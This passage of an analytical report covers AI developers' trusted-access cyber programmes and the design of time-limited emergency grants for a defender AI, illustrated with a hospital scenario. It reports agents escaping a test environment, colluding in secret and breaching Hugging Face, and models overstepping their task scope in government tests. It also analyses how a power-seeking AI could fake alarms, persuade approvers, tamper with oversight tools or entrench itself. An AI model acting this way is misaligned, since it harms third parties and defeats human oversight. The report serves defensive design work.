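| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Organizations and individuals | Mostly defensive work, similar to Defense Access |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organizations | Advanced security testing, with access to special cyber models |

Both companies require individuals to prove their identity, and OpenAI also requires a physical security key. For Red Team Access, an organization must attest that it runs background checks, controls its staff's devices and limits outgoing network traffic. It must also show that its testers are qualified. Anthropic and the US government jointly review applicants for Specialized Access. Anthropic says it is also more cautious about organizations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers, and about places where someone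 could force an organization to hand over its access.

Both companies approve customers rather than individual tasks. However, Anthropic asks in-house red teams (staff who test their employer's systems by attacking them) to confirm that someone with authority over the systems authorizes each test in advance. That person is a second approver, but the customer chooses them, and Anthropic relies on the customer's statement that they authorize each test.

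A company that may need these models during an attack has to arrange access beforehand, as it would with a break-glass account. Anthropic aims to answer applications for Defense Access in two days and for Red Team Access in two weeks, but high demand has made the wait for Red Team Access longer.

### What the developers loosen

Separate screening software may block a request, or the model may refuse it because its developer trained it to. Daybreak Blue removed the screening from GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's strongest public model at the time, but left the trained refusals in place. On a set of advanced requests, such as getting past a login, the model answered 1.5% with screening and 2.0% without, according to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026). OpenAI then trained a separate model to refuse less. This model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, is available only to Daybreak Red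 customers and answered 95.0% of the same requests.

Turning off screening is easier for a developer to reverse than training a model not to refuse. OpenAI can turn screening back on for a customer at any time, but it can restore a model's refusals only by training it again, so it has to withdraw the whole model instead.

In November 2026, OpenAI at first reduced refusals in GPT-6 Astra, a stronger successor to an earlier model, only for Red customers. By the end of the month, it had extended this to people with Blue access who worked in a Red-approved organization. Reduced refusals in the newer GPT-6.2 Astra still required Red.

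The looser setting is off by default, so approved users must also switch it on. With earlier models, a program that did not specify a setting got the loosest one its owner was approved for. Starting with GPT-6.1 Terra, such a program gets the standard setting, in line with Saltzer and Schroeder's advice on fail-safe defaults. This prevents accidental use, but an approved user can still turn on the looser setting without anyone else's agreement.

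Anthropic tested its access tiers by having Claude Opus 5.5 attempt ten simulated attacks five times each per tier. Without special access, the safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. Under Defense Access, they blocked 46, and the other four succeeded. Under Red Team Access, they blocked none, and the model completed 34, or 68%, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026). With no safeguards, it completed 67.6%, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026).

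The safeguards for Red Team Access made no measurable difference on these ten challenges. They should still block some acts that Anthropic prohibits in every tier, such as deploying ransomware. For most other attacks, protection depends on Anthropic approving the right people and noticing if it approves the wrong ones.

### Monitoring and withdrawing access

Anthropic normally keeps data from approved customers' use so that it can look for misuse, and by default it requires that people can review the warnings its software raises. Some customers are exempt from data retention and can still use the programme. Amazon's Bedrock service does not yet support human review of warnings, so for now only exempt customers can use the programme there. After an incident, Anthropic would therefore find it hardest to reconstruct how customers on Bedrock had used the programme.

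Anthropic plans to let eligible organizations store the data in cloud systems they control. This would protect their secrets better, as long as they cannot delete the logs.

Anthropic may "review, narrow, or withdraw" access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies. If an organization with Red Team Access adds a 76th user, all its workspaces automatically lose the looser safeguards until the number falls again. An administrator who exceeds the limit by adding a colleague during an attack could cut off the whole team. OpenAI was due to withdraw access from individuals who had not set up a hardware key by 1 October 2026.

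Neither company's programme page lists an end date for an approved customer's access. Anthropic makes some customers replace their access keys every seven days, which limits how long a stolen key works, but customers can keep getting new keys. In this report's terms, these customers have standing privilege rather than a lease.

Developers can withdraw access to their models very quickly because the models run on their servers, but the withdrawal can also be too broad. After Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US government barred foreign nationals from using them. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (DeBardeleben, 2026) reports that Anthropic briefly suspended both models for everyone because it could not check users' nationality in real time. A company that relied on either model to respond to an attack would have lost access through no fault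 of its own.

### Vulnerabilities found and fixed

Glasswing's members reported at least 129,000 verified security vulnerabilities between April and July 2026. Anthropic found another 5,500 by scanning open-source software, which many products depend on. More than 33,000 of the total had a high or critical severity rating.

Anthropic added up the findings from a survey in which members reported their own counts. Only 33 organizations supplied figures, and they classified flaws differently. Anthropic expects the true number to be at least five times higher, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*, but Anthropic has a commercial interest in a large number.

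Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* puts the number of patches at just over 9,300, about 7% of the number of flaws reported. The share of flaws fixed could be higher, because one patch can fix several flaws and some members may not have counted patches. A list of the unfixed flaws would be as attractive to thieves as a stored decryption key. Two days after announcing the figures, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that it had not yet achieved "a sufficient reduction in cyber risk."

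Outsiders have confirmed some of OpenAI's results. Google fixed a serious flaw in Chrome that OpenAI's researchers had found with GPT-5.6-Cyber. In November, OpenAI released a more powerful model, GPT-6 Cyber, to some Red customers. OpenAI's researchers had used it to find 81 unknown flaws in Firefox, all of which the browser's maker, Mozilla, rated as high severity, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams*.

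The same model helped write working attacks on 948 flaws, 588 of them previously unknown, in Linux, an operating system that runs many of the world's servers. The search cost $1.2 million, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*, or about $1,270 per flaw. It is less clear how many of the flaws have working fixes. One press account reports that the owners had patched all of them, while others mention only patches that OpenAI had prepared or proposed.

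None of these counts shows how much of the benefit came from looser limits. Measuring that would require giving the public model to some teams and the restricted model to similar teams, then comparing how many flaws each team fixed. The comparison might favour looser limits. Some researchers told TechCrunch that even Daybreak Blue leaves them at a disadvantage against attackers who download an openly available model and remove its safeguards.

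### Tests with the safeguards switched off

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, has examined how far models go beyond their instructions when the developer's safeguards are off. In one set of tests in 2026, it recorded 19 unsanctioned actions on the internet, in 10 of 122 runs (8%). Because the sample is small, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 15%.

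In another set of tests, the institute used a full simulation and switched off OpenAI's cyber screening. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026).

These percentages do not estimate how often Astra attacks outsiders in ordinary use. The public version has the screening that the institute removed, and most users never give it a task in which such an attack would help. A model might also behave differently if it detected that it was in a simulation. The gap between the two models does not prove that Astra was more inclined to overstep, because the institute counted only completed attacks, and GPT-5.6 Sol may have tried more often than it succeeded.

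The tests show that Astra's training could not be relied on to keep it within its task. They resemble trusted access more closely than public use, because Daybreak Red reduces some of the same safeguards. A more useful test of Daybreak would leave on the monitoring its customers have, then measure how many attacks got through and how soon anyone noticed.

OpenAI has since reported that, without special safety instructions, GPT-5.6-Cyber overstepped its limits in 5.51% of runs and GPT-6 Cyber in only 0.07%, according to IBTimes Australia. But OpenAI ran this test itself, and it had trained GPT-6 Cyber on a simulation of a breach its agents caused in July, so the model may do less well in situations that look different. Even if 1,200 agents each had only an independent 0.07% chance of overstepping their limits, the chance that at least one would do so is 57% (1 − 0.9993¹²⁰⁰).

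### Breaches during the developers' own tests

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its agents could turn known flaws into working attacks. For the test, it had made the agents less likely to refuse requests and relied on a closed test environment to contain them. The agents got out and broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. DeBardeleben reports that Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 of their actions.

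METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, investigated the agents' behaviour. Although the agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, about 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. METR concluded that the main motive seemed to be finding out how the test scored them.

The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on the 16th. OpenAI established only on the 20th that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). The isolation around the test and between the agents had failed, and Hugging Face noticed the attack before the people running the test did. The attack averaged about four actions a minute, too many for anyone to approve each one, but a single alert when an agent first reached an outside system might have been enough.

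On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organizations during misconfigured tests, the earliest in April. Malicious software from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The months between the first breach and the disclosure include the time Anthropic took to notice and investigate. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September, Reuters reported.

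### Pauses, then stronger models

In response, Anthropic halted outside cyber tests and paused its riskier training for several weeks, and OpenAI suspended one kind of training for two weeks in August. After an agent in training got past a restriction on its internet access on 20 September, OpenAI paused other training and tool use for its most capable models. It also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests, according to Reuters.

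OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. On 5 November it announced GPT-6 Cyber, trained to stay within the limits researchers set, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*. The model came with extra monitoring and checks on whether its behaviour matched the user's authorization. Twelve days later, the company published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), a safety report on two newer models. The next day, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described protections ranging from closed environments during research to monitoring after release.

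The added safeguards may well justify the new releases. But OpenAI both declared the pause and decided when it was confident enough to end it, while its competitors had no obligation to wait. This arrangement has the same weakness as letting a president renew a national emergency alone, although the temptation here is to end the pause too early.

### Three different causes

Some of these incidents happened because people set permissions wrongly, most clearly in Anthropic's misconfigured tests. A model in such a test may attack a real company while treating it as part of the exercise, so training the model to respect limits would not help much. The developer has to correct the settings and check them from inside the test environment before each run.

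In other cases, a model may exceed a permission it understood. Astra's attacks in the British simulation are an example if the institute had made the limits clear. The Hugging Face breach is harder to classify. DeBardeleben objects to saying that the model "went rogue", because after the containment failed, the agents kept pursuing the goal OpenAI had given them. That is a good reason to blame OpenAI's setup, but agents can knowingly break a limit while pursuing an assigned goal.

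The third cause is that humans notice late. This delay made the Hugging Face breach worse regardless of what the agents understood, because OpenAI could not stop an attack it did not know about.

Break-glass design helps most when people would otherwise notice a problem too late. Every use of a dangerous permission should alert someone other than the user, and a lease forces a decision when it expires, even if nobody reads the alerts. The design helps less when permissions are set wrongly. Writing down an envelope and getting a second person's approval may expose a mistake in the plan, but not a firewall that fails to enforce the plan. Drills can find enforcement failures if staff try to reach forbidden systems from the agent's own machine.

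Break-glass design is least effective against a model that knowingly exceeds its permissions, because such a model does not ask for approval. DeBardeleben points out that the threat of punishment, which restrains a human employee, has no direct equivalent for an AI agent. The identity checks in the trusted-access programmes likewise give people a reason to behave but do not deter the model. Stopping such a model therefore requires barriers that it cannot change. In August, OpenAI required hardware keys for individual users, but it only encouraged customers to turn on software that reviews an agent's riskier actions before they run.

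Both sets of breaches also happened in tests, when nobody had declared an emergency. A developer that reduces a model's refusals for a test is granting the model extra permission, even if it is supposed to stay in a closed environment. The developer could require a second approver, an end time and an outside alert for each test, as it would for an emergency account.

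## Designing an emergency grant for a defender AI

Anthropic and OpenAI give approved customers looser limits at all times. An emergency grant would instead give a defender AI extra permissions during an attack and withdraw them afterwards. It is worth the risk only if the AI's everyday limits would stop it from defending people well.

### The case for loosening a defender's limits

An attacking AI can break into strangers' computers, spend stolen money and ignore the law, while a defender that obeys its limits cannot. In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano (2019) described the assumption that whatever strategy an unaligned AI (one whose goals conflict with people's) uses to gain long-term influence, a similarly sized group of humans can use a comparable one and gain about as much. If this holds, the defender could still keep up. Christiano meant the assumption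 as a premise for other arguments.

In the comments, Wei Dai objected that an AI that lets people correct it must also respect their mistakes, and unaligned AI systems could exploit those mistakes. People also cannot copy a strategy they don't understand. Christiano replied that the AI should do what its users would want on reflection, which includes staying in control. That answers part of the objection, but an approver with five minutes to decide has little time to reflect.

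AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argued in his 2022 essay *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* that destroying things is often easier than protecting them. He added that people may distrust their own AI too much to let it act quickly, and that they expect it to obey the law.

Threats of punishment may not help either. Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) point out in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, a Los Alamos laboratory paper, that deterrence needs an adversary that considers the penalties it faces and changes its behaviour to avoid them. Sanctions, lawsuits and even military force may have little effect on an AI that can copy itself and secure its own computing power. The paper recommends preparing specialist teams and resources before such a system appears.

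The other reason for a grant is speed, because human approval takes minutes at best and some attacks may be over by then. But the attack on Hugging Face lasted three days, so OpenAI's staff would have had time to stop it if an alert had reached them.

An emergency grant is most useful against attackers that can beat a defender's everyday permissions but still depend on networks the defender can reach. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* suggests that an AI expecting deletion might attack early, even with poor odds. Everyday permissions may be enough to stop an attacker that weak. Extra permissions would not help against some stronger attackers. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* argues that a much stronger AI could bypass network defences by hiding, building its own factories and improving itself until it had an attack that worked.

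### Pressure to grant too much

Decision-makers may loosen an AI's limits during a conflict even if the case for doing so is weak. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) suggest in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* that leaders under threat value speed and autonomy more, and so give AI systems riskier permissions. These might include reading military secrets, issuing commands or acting without approval. Kempkey and colleagues expect the effect to be strongest in fragile states during long wars, where AI may replace officials who would otherwise supervise it.

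Kempkey and colleagues call their argument about losing control of AI the most speculative part of their paper, and both of its steps still need evidence. Leaders at war might instead avoid unpredictable systems, since a failure could be disastrous. AI could also strengthen supervision by improving records and coordination. Still, the possibility of losing control is a good reason to set a grant's limits before a crisis and make them hard to widen during one.

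### The design in order

Suppose a hospital group has 300 servers and a defender AI. Normally, the AI can read network logs, quarantine suspicious files and block outside addresses. During a serious attack, it may also need to disconnect servers. That stops an intruder from spreading, but it can also stop the hospitals' work.

The process starts with an alarm from sources the AI does not control. The group uses decoy servers that no legitimate program has reason to contact, traffic measurements from its internet provider, and reports from other hospitals. Two of these sources must agree before anyone can approve a grant. The AI's own warning can alert people, but it does not count toward the two. The AI must not be able to reach the decoys, or it could set off the alarm itself.

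The envelope is already in place. It allows the AI to disconnect up to 40 servers, except those on a protected list that includes intensive care. It excludes the central log, the backups, administrator accounts, the approvers' accounts and the AI's own time limit.

The envelope also has to account for other AI agents that the defender can influence. Parisel proposes a way to find them before granting permissions. Two agents "meet" if one can write to something the other reads, or if they can exchange messages. If they share a resource, the method compares everything the first agent can write with everything the second can read. If they exchange messages, it compares everything either agent can do with everything the other can do. It then takes the highest score of any pair:

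score = 2^−(2D + 1) × sensitivity.

D is the depth, in the organization's hierarchy, of the smallest unit that contains both resources. It is 0 if that unit is the whole organization. Sensitivity ranges from 1 to 2. Suppose the defender AI writes repair tickets and changes firewall settings, while a second agent reads the tickets and the payroll. Only the organization as a whole contains both the firewall and the payroll, so the score is between 0.5 and 1. Two resources in the same team, at depth 2, would score at most about 0.06. If the hospital group investigates every score of 0.25 or more, it will examine the route from the defender AI to the payroll agent. The score shows that the route exists, but not that anyone could exploit it.

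Two people make the decision, one from the security team and one who runs hospital services and can judge what a disconnection would do to patients. The group keeps five people on call and lets any pair with one person from each side approve. If each person has an independent 70% chance of answering within five minutes, the chance that at least two do is 96.9%. The chance of getting one from each side is lower, so the group should have at least two of each on call.

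Approval produces a narrow token, which a separate program enforces. He and Yu (2026), in *Sovereign Execution Broker*, built a prototype of such a program for cloud systems. It works like the revocable forwarder described earlier, with more checks:

1. The AI proposes an exact change, such as opening one port on a firewall.
2. A separate system checks the proposal against policy and signs a certificate for it.
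3. The broker confirms that the request matches the certificate, and that the certificate is genuine, current, unrevoked and unused.
4. It also checks whether the target has changed since approval.
5. The broker obtains a short-lived credential, makes the change and signs a record of the result.

The AI never needs its own credential. The broker's checks typically took 0.03 seconds in one kind of system and 0.14 seconds in another, so the human decision causes nearly all the delay. At its strictest setting, the check for changes rejected 4.2% of requests in a simulation because something else had altered the target. A network under attack changes constantly, so the hospital's broker should check only for changes that would make a disconnection unsafe.

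The lease lasts 20 minutes, and only the approvers can renew it. The credentials in He and Yu's prototype last 60 seconds in one system and 900 in the other, so a credential issued just before the lease ends could outlast it. The broker has to refuse further changes once the lease ends, even if it still holds a working credential.

Each request, including refused ones, goes immediately to a log that another organization runs. Someone there reads the log during the emergency and can phone the approvers.

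It takes two approvers to make the grant, but any one approver can withdraw it. In the prototype, every certificate carries a number, and raising the system's current number cancels all certificates with the old number. The broker took 2.6 seconds on average, and 5.2 at most, to start refusing them. If the broker cannot check for revocations, it refuses everything after five seconds. This keeps a revoked AI from continuing, but it also lets an attacker block the defender's access by cutting the connection used for those checks. People therefore need a separate emergency route.

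The last step is a recovery check by people who took no part in the response. They compare accounts, permissions and settings with a copy from before the attack. They also replace any passwords the AI could have read, discard its working memory of the incident and test that its extra permissions no longer work.

### One attack, minute by minute

The following attack is invented, and all its timings are illustrative.

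| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 02:00 | A rogue AI agent signs in to a scheduling server with a stolen password and starts copying itself to other servers. |
| 02:01 | The defender AI notices the sign-ins. Using its everyday permissions, it blocks the outside address and quarantines two files. Its warning wakes the duty engineer. |
| 02:03 | The rogue agent contacts a decoy server. |
| 02:04 | The internet provider reports eight times the usual outgoing traffic. With two alarms in agreement, the system calls all five approvers. |
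| 02:06 | A security manager and a hospital manager answer. They read the decoy's log and the provider's figures before they look at the AI's request. |
| 02:09 | The hospital manager adds the maternity ward's server to the protected list. Both approve the grant, which lasts until 02:29. |
| 02:11 | The defender AI has disconnected 14 servers. |
| 02:15 | It asks to reset the administrators' passwords. The broker refuses, because this is outside the envelope. The duty engineer resets them with the break-glass account while a colleague watches. |
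| 02:22 | The outside log reader sees no sign of intrusion on one of the disconnected servers and phones the security manager. An engineer checks the server and reconnects it. |
| 02:27 | The decoys are quiet and traffic is normal. The security manager withdraws the grant two minutes early, and the broker refuses a test request from the AI's machine. |
| 03:00 | Staff begin rebuilding the 13 infected servers from clean copies. |
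| 10:00 | Reviewers start the recovery checks. They also ask why the AI disconnected a healthy server. |

Thirteen infections in just over nine minutes means the number doubled about every two and a half minutes. If it had doubled every 30 seconds, the rogue agent would have reached all 300 servers shortly after 02:04, before either approver answered. Approval during the attack would have come too late to stop the spread, however carefully the group had chosen its approvers.

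The most important refusal came at 02:15, when the AI asked for permission to reset passwords. Resetting them was a sensible response to a stolen password, but an AI that could reset every administrator's password could also lock out everyone able to stop it.

### Three ways to authorize emergency action

The hospital used three kinds of authorization that night. It could have relied on any one of them alone.

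| Option | Typical delay | Main weakness | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advance authorization of reversible actions | Under a second | An attacker may trick the AI into many small harmful actions | Blocking addresses, quarantining files |
| Approval at the time | Minutes | Approvers may be asleep, rushed or misled | Disconnecting servers that people use |
| Emergency powers reserved for humans | Minutes to hours | People may be too slow, or someone may steal their credentials | Resetting administrator passwords, stopping the central log |

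Advance authorization is the only option that works against an attack lasting seconds. Its instructions may be wrong for the emergency, as American presidents' advance nuclear instructions once were, but staff can undo a mistaken block the next morning. Limiting the total number of blocked addresses still matters, because blocking one may be harmless but blocking 10,000 could cut off every patient trying to reach the hospital.

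When people approve each request as it arises, they can consider things the AI may not know, such as which ward is busy. This works poorly for frequent decisions, because approvers who see dozens of requests may stop reading them.

In He and Yu's design, AI agents can make ordinary certified changes, but only a human operator can sign an emergency override, under a separate policy. The broker checks the signature and the policy, sends an alert and records the override. The agents have no access to the emergency credentials, so an agent that invented a crisis would gain no new permissions.

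But the operator's credentials could also be stolen. The paper lists local operators who attempt malicious overrides among its possible adversaries, yet its design does not require a second signature for an override. Adding one would be safer. The researchers tested only the automated route, so they did not measure how well people would manage the emergency one.

A hospital should probably combine the options based on the earlier categories of actions: reversible, costly and threatening to oversight. The AI could take reversible actions on its own but would need human approval for costly ones, and only people could take actions that threaten oversight. If attacks become too fast for human approval, the group could make more actions reversible instead of giving the AI more authority. For example, a standby pharmacy server would make it much less harmful to disconnect the main one by mistake.

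### The break-even chance of misuse

Even within an envelope, a grant carries some chance that the AI will use it to escape human control for good. Let p be the chance that the alarm is real, B the damage the grant would avert if it is, and C the loss if people permanently lose control. If q is the chance that the grant leads to that loss, its expected benefit is p × B and its expected cost is q × C. The grant is worth making only if

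q < p × B ÷ C.

Suppose the alarm has an even chance of being real, the grant would prevent 10 units of damage if it is, and permanent loss of control would cause 1,000 units. The grant's expected benefit is 0.5 × 10, or 5 units. If the chance of permanent loss of control is higher than 5 ÷ 1,000, or 0.5%, the hospital should refuse the grant and accept the damage from any attack.

B includes only the damage that the AI's everyday permissions and the human responders could not prevent. If these would prevent 8 of the 10 units of damage, B is 2 and the limit falls to 0.1%. False alarms also lower the limit. If each needless grant does 2 units of harm by interrupting hospital work, the limit in the original example falls from 0.5% to 0.4% (0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 2 = 4, divided by 1,000).

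The risk also accumulates with each grant. If every grant independently carries a 0.5% chance of permanent loss, the chance of at least one such loss in 100 grants is 39% (1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰).

Nobody can yet measure q well enough to apply this rule reliably. Showing with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 0.5% would take 598 representative grants with no permanent misuse. A hospital might have two emergencies a year, so the AI's developer would replace the model long before the hospital had collected enough cases. Simulated attacks can supply more cases, but an AI that recognizes a simulation may behave better than it would in a real emergency. The tests described earlier also found widely different rates of models overstepping their limits, and they did not measure permanent loss of control, which is rarer and harder to recognize.

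The calculation is more useful for designing the envelope. If the envelope caps the worst possible loss at 20 units, the limit rises from 0.5% to 25% (0.5 × 10 ÷ 20), which testing could plausibly establish. But if the AI can break out of the envelope, the worst possible loss is 1,000 again, and the designer has to estimate the chance of a breakout instead.

### If the AI exaggerates the threat

A defender AI that wants more power has a reason to report an emergency. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the AI is secretly seeking power. Suppose also that real attacks justify an alarm in 1% of months, and that a power-seeking AI would raise a false alarm every month. If the hospital relies on the AI's word, an alarm means there is about a 50% chance that the AI is seeking power:

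0.01 ÷ (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.01) = 0.503.

If the alarm comes only from sources that the AI cannot influence, the chance stays at 1%. This is the strongest reason to ignore the AI's warning when deciding whether an emergency exists. But even 1% is twice the break-even limit if such an AI would certainly turn a grant into a permanent loss, so the grant still needs a tight envelope.

The AI might also let a small, real attack grow until the outside alarms went off. The best safeguard is to plant harmless attacks that the AI should be able to stop with its everyday permissions, and to compare its results with those of another company's defender. Generous and colleagues warn that developers train AI systems on the methods people use to detect malicious behaviour. They compare this to handing over war plans. The hospital should at least keep the locations of its decoys and the timing of its drills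 out of anything the AI reads.

These precautions should catch a careless or clumsy exaggeration. They are not enough against an AI that can tell drills from real attacks, because it could pass every drill and still let a real attack grow.

### If the AI persuades its approvers

An AI could also use a real alarm to talk approvers into granting too much. Generous and colleagues cite a controversial Swiss study, conducted on Reddit, in which AI changed strongly held opinions about 15% of the time, far more often than people did. That figure does not predict how often an AI would persuade an approver who can check an independent log but is also tired and afraid of doing nothing.

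The best response is to give the AI very little opportunity to argue for its request. It submits only the proposed action, the list of servers and a reference to the relevant log entries, with no free text. One approver examines independent evidence without seeing the request and lists the servers that seem to need disconnecting. The other compares that list with the AI's. The approvers can widen the limits on emergency permissions only in a separate meeting after the emergency.

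Human approval is adequate for simple actions that a person can judge, such as disconnecting a server that has contacted a decoy, but it is much weaker for complex ones. A commenter on Christiano's post distinguished plans that a person can understand unaided from plans that a person can evaluate only by following a procedure with help from AI. Approvers who rely on such a procedure must also trust the AI that helps them, and it may make the same mistakes as the defender. If they refuse everything they do not understand, they lose some of the advantage that justified using the defender. Nobody has a good answer to this, so grants should stay simple enough for people to judge, even if that makes them less effective.

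### If the AI alters its overseers' tools

The hospital's envelope bars the AI from touching logs, backups and approvers' accounts, but a rule helps only if software enforces it. The researchers He and Yu tested their broker on 1,000 cases in each of nine scenarios, such as requests with no valid certificate or with one already used, and it blocked all 9,000. This is good evidence that the checks work as written. But they chose the faults themselves, and their security argument depends on the broker, the signing keys and the cloud provider's own controls being sound.

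A defender AI is likely to be good at finding flaws in software like the broker, since that is part of its job. The best response is to make the broker small, run it on separate machines, and have a different company send test requests and compare the outside log with what the hospital's screens show. If the two disagree, staff should disconnect the AI before investigating. They need a way to do this that doesn't depend on the broker, such as a physical switch on the AI's network connection.

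This reply is inadequate against an AI that can copy itself elsewhere before anyone reaches the switch. An organization that thinks its defender could do so should not make the grant, because it could not rely on the lease or the withdrawal procedure to end the AI's access.

### If the AI becomes too useful to switch off

An AI could follow every rule and still end up with permanent power because people come to depend on it. Each successful defence gives people a reason to renew the grant, and staff can lose the skill to take over, as in the earlier firewall example. Similarly, Kempkey and colleagues write that early decisions to deploy AI in war may be hard to reverse once infrastructure depends on it.

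The break-even rule makes this problem worse. If nobody else can defend the hospital any longer, the damage the grant averts may rise from 10 units to 100, which raises the acceptable chance of permanent misuse from 0.5% to 5% even though the AI is no safer.

A hospital can guard against this by running without the AI for one day each quarter, as suggested earlier, and by keeping a simpler backup defender from another supplier. It could also cap the total time under emergency grants at, say, 24 hours a month. Once the cap was reached, the board would have to hire more people, improve the ordinary defences, or openly decide to let the AI keep the permission all the time.

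These measures work if attacks come in bursts with quiet periods between them. If serious attacks never stop, people could die on any day the hospital goes without the AI, and a board would find it very hard to insist on going without it. The pressure would be greater if a competitor or an enemy state kept its own AI running. No approval rule or time limit is adequate at that stage, because the approvers could refuse only by accepting a disaster. The hospital has to keep other ways of defending itself while it can still manage without the AI.
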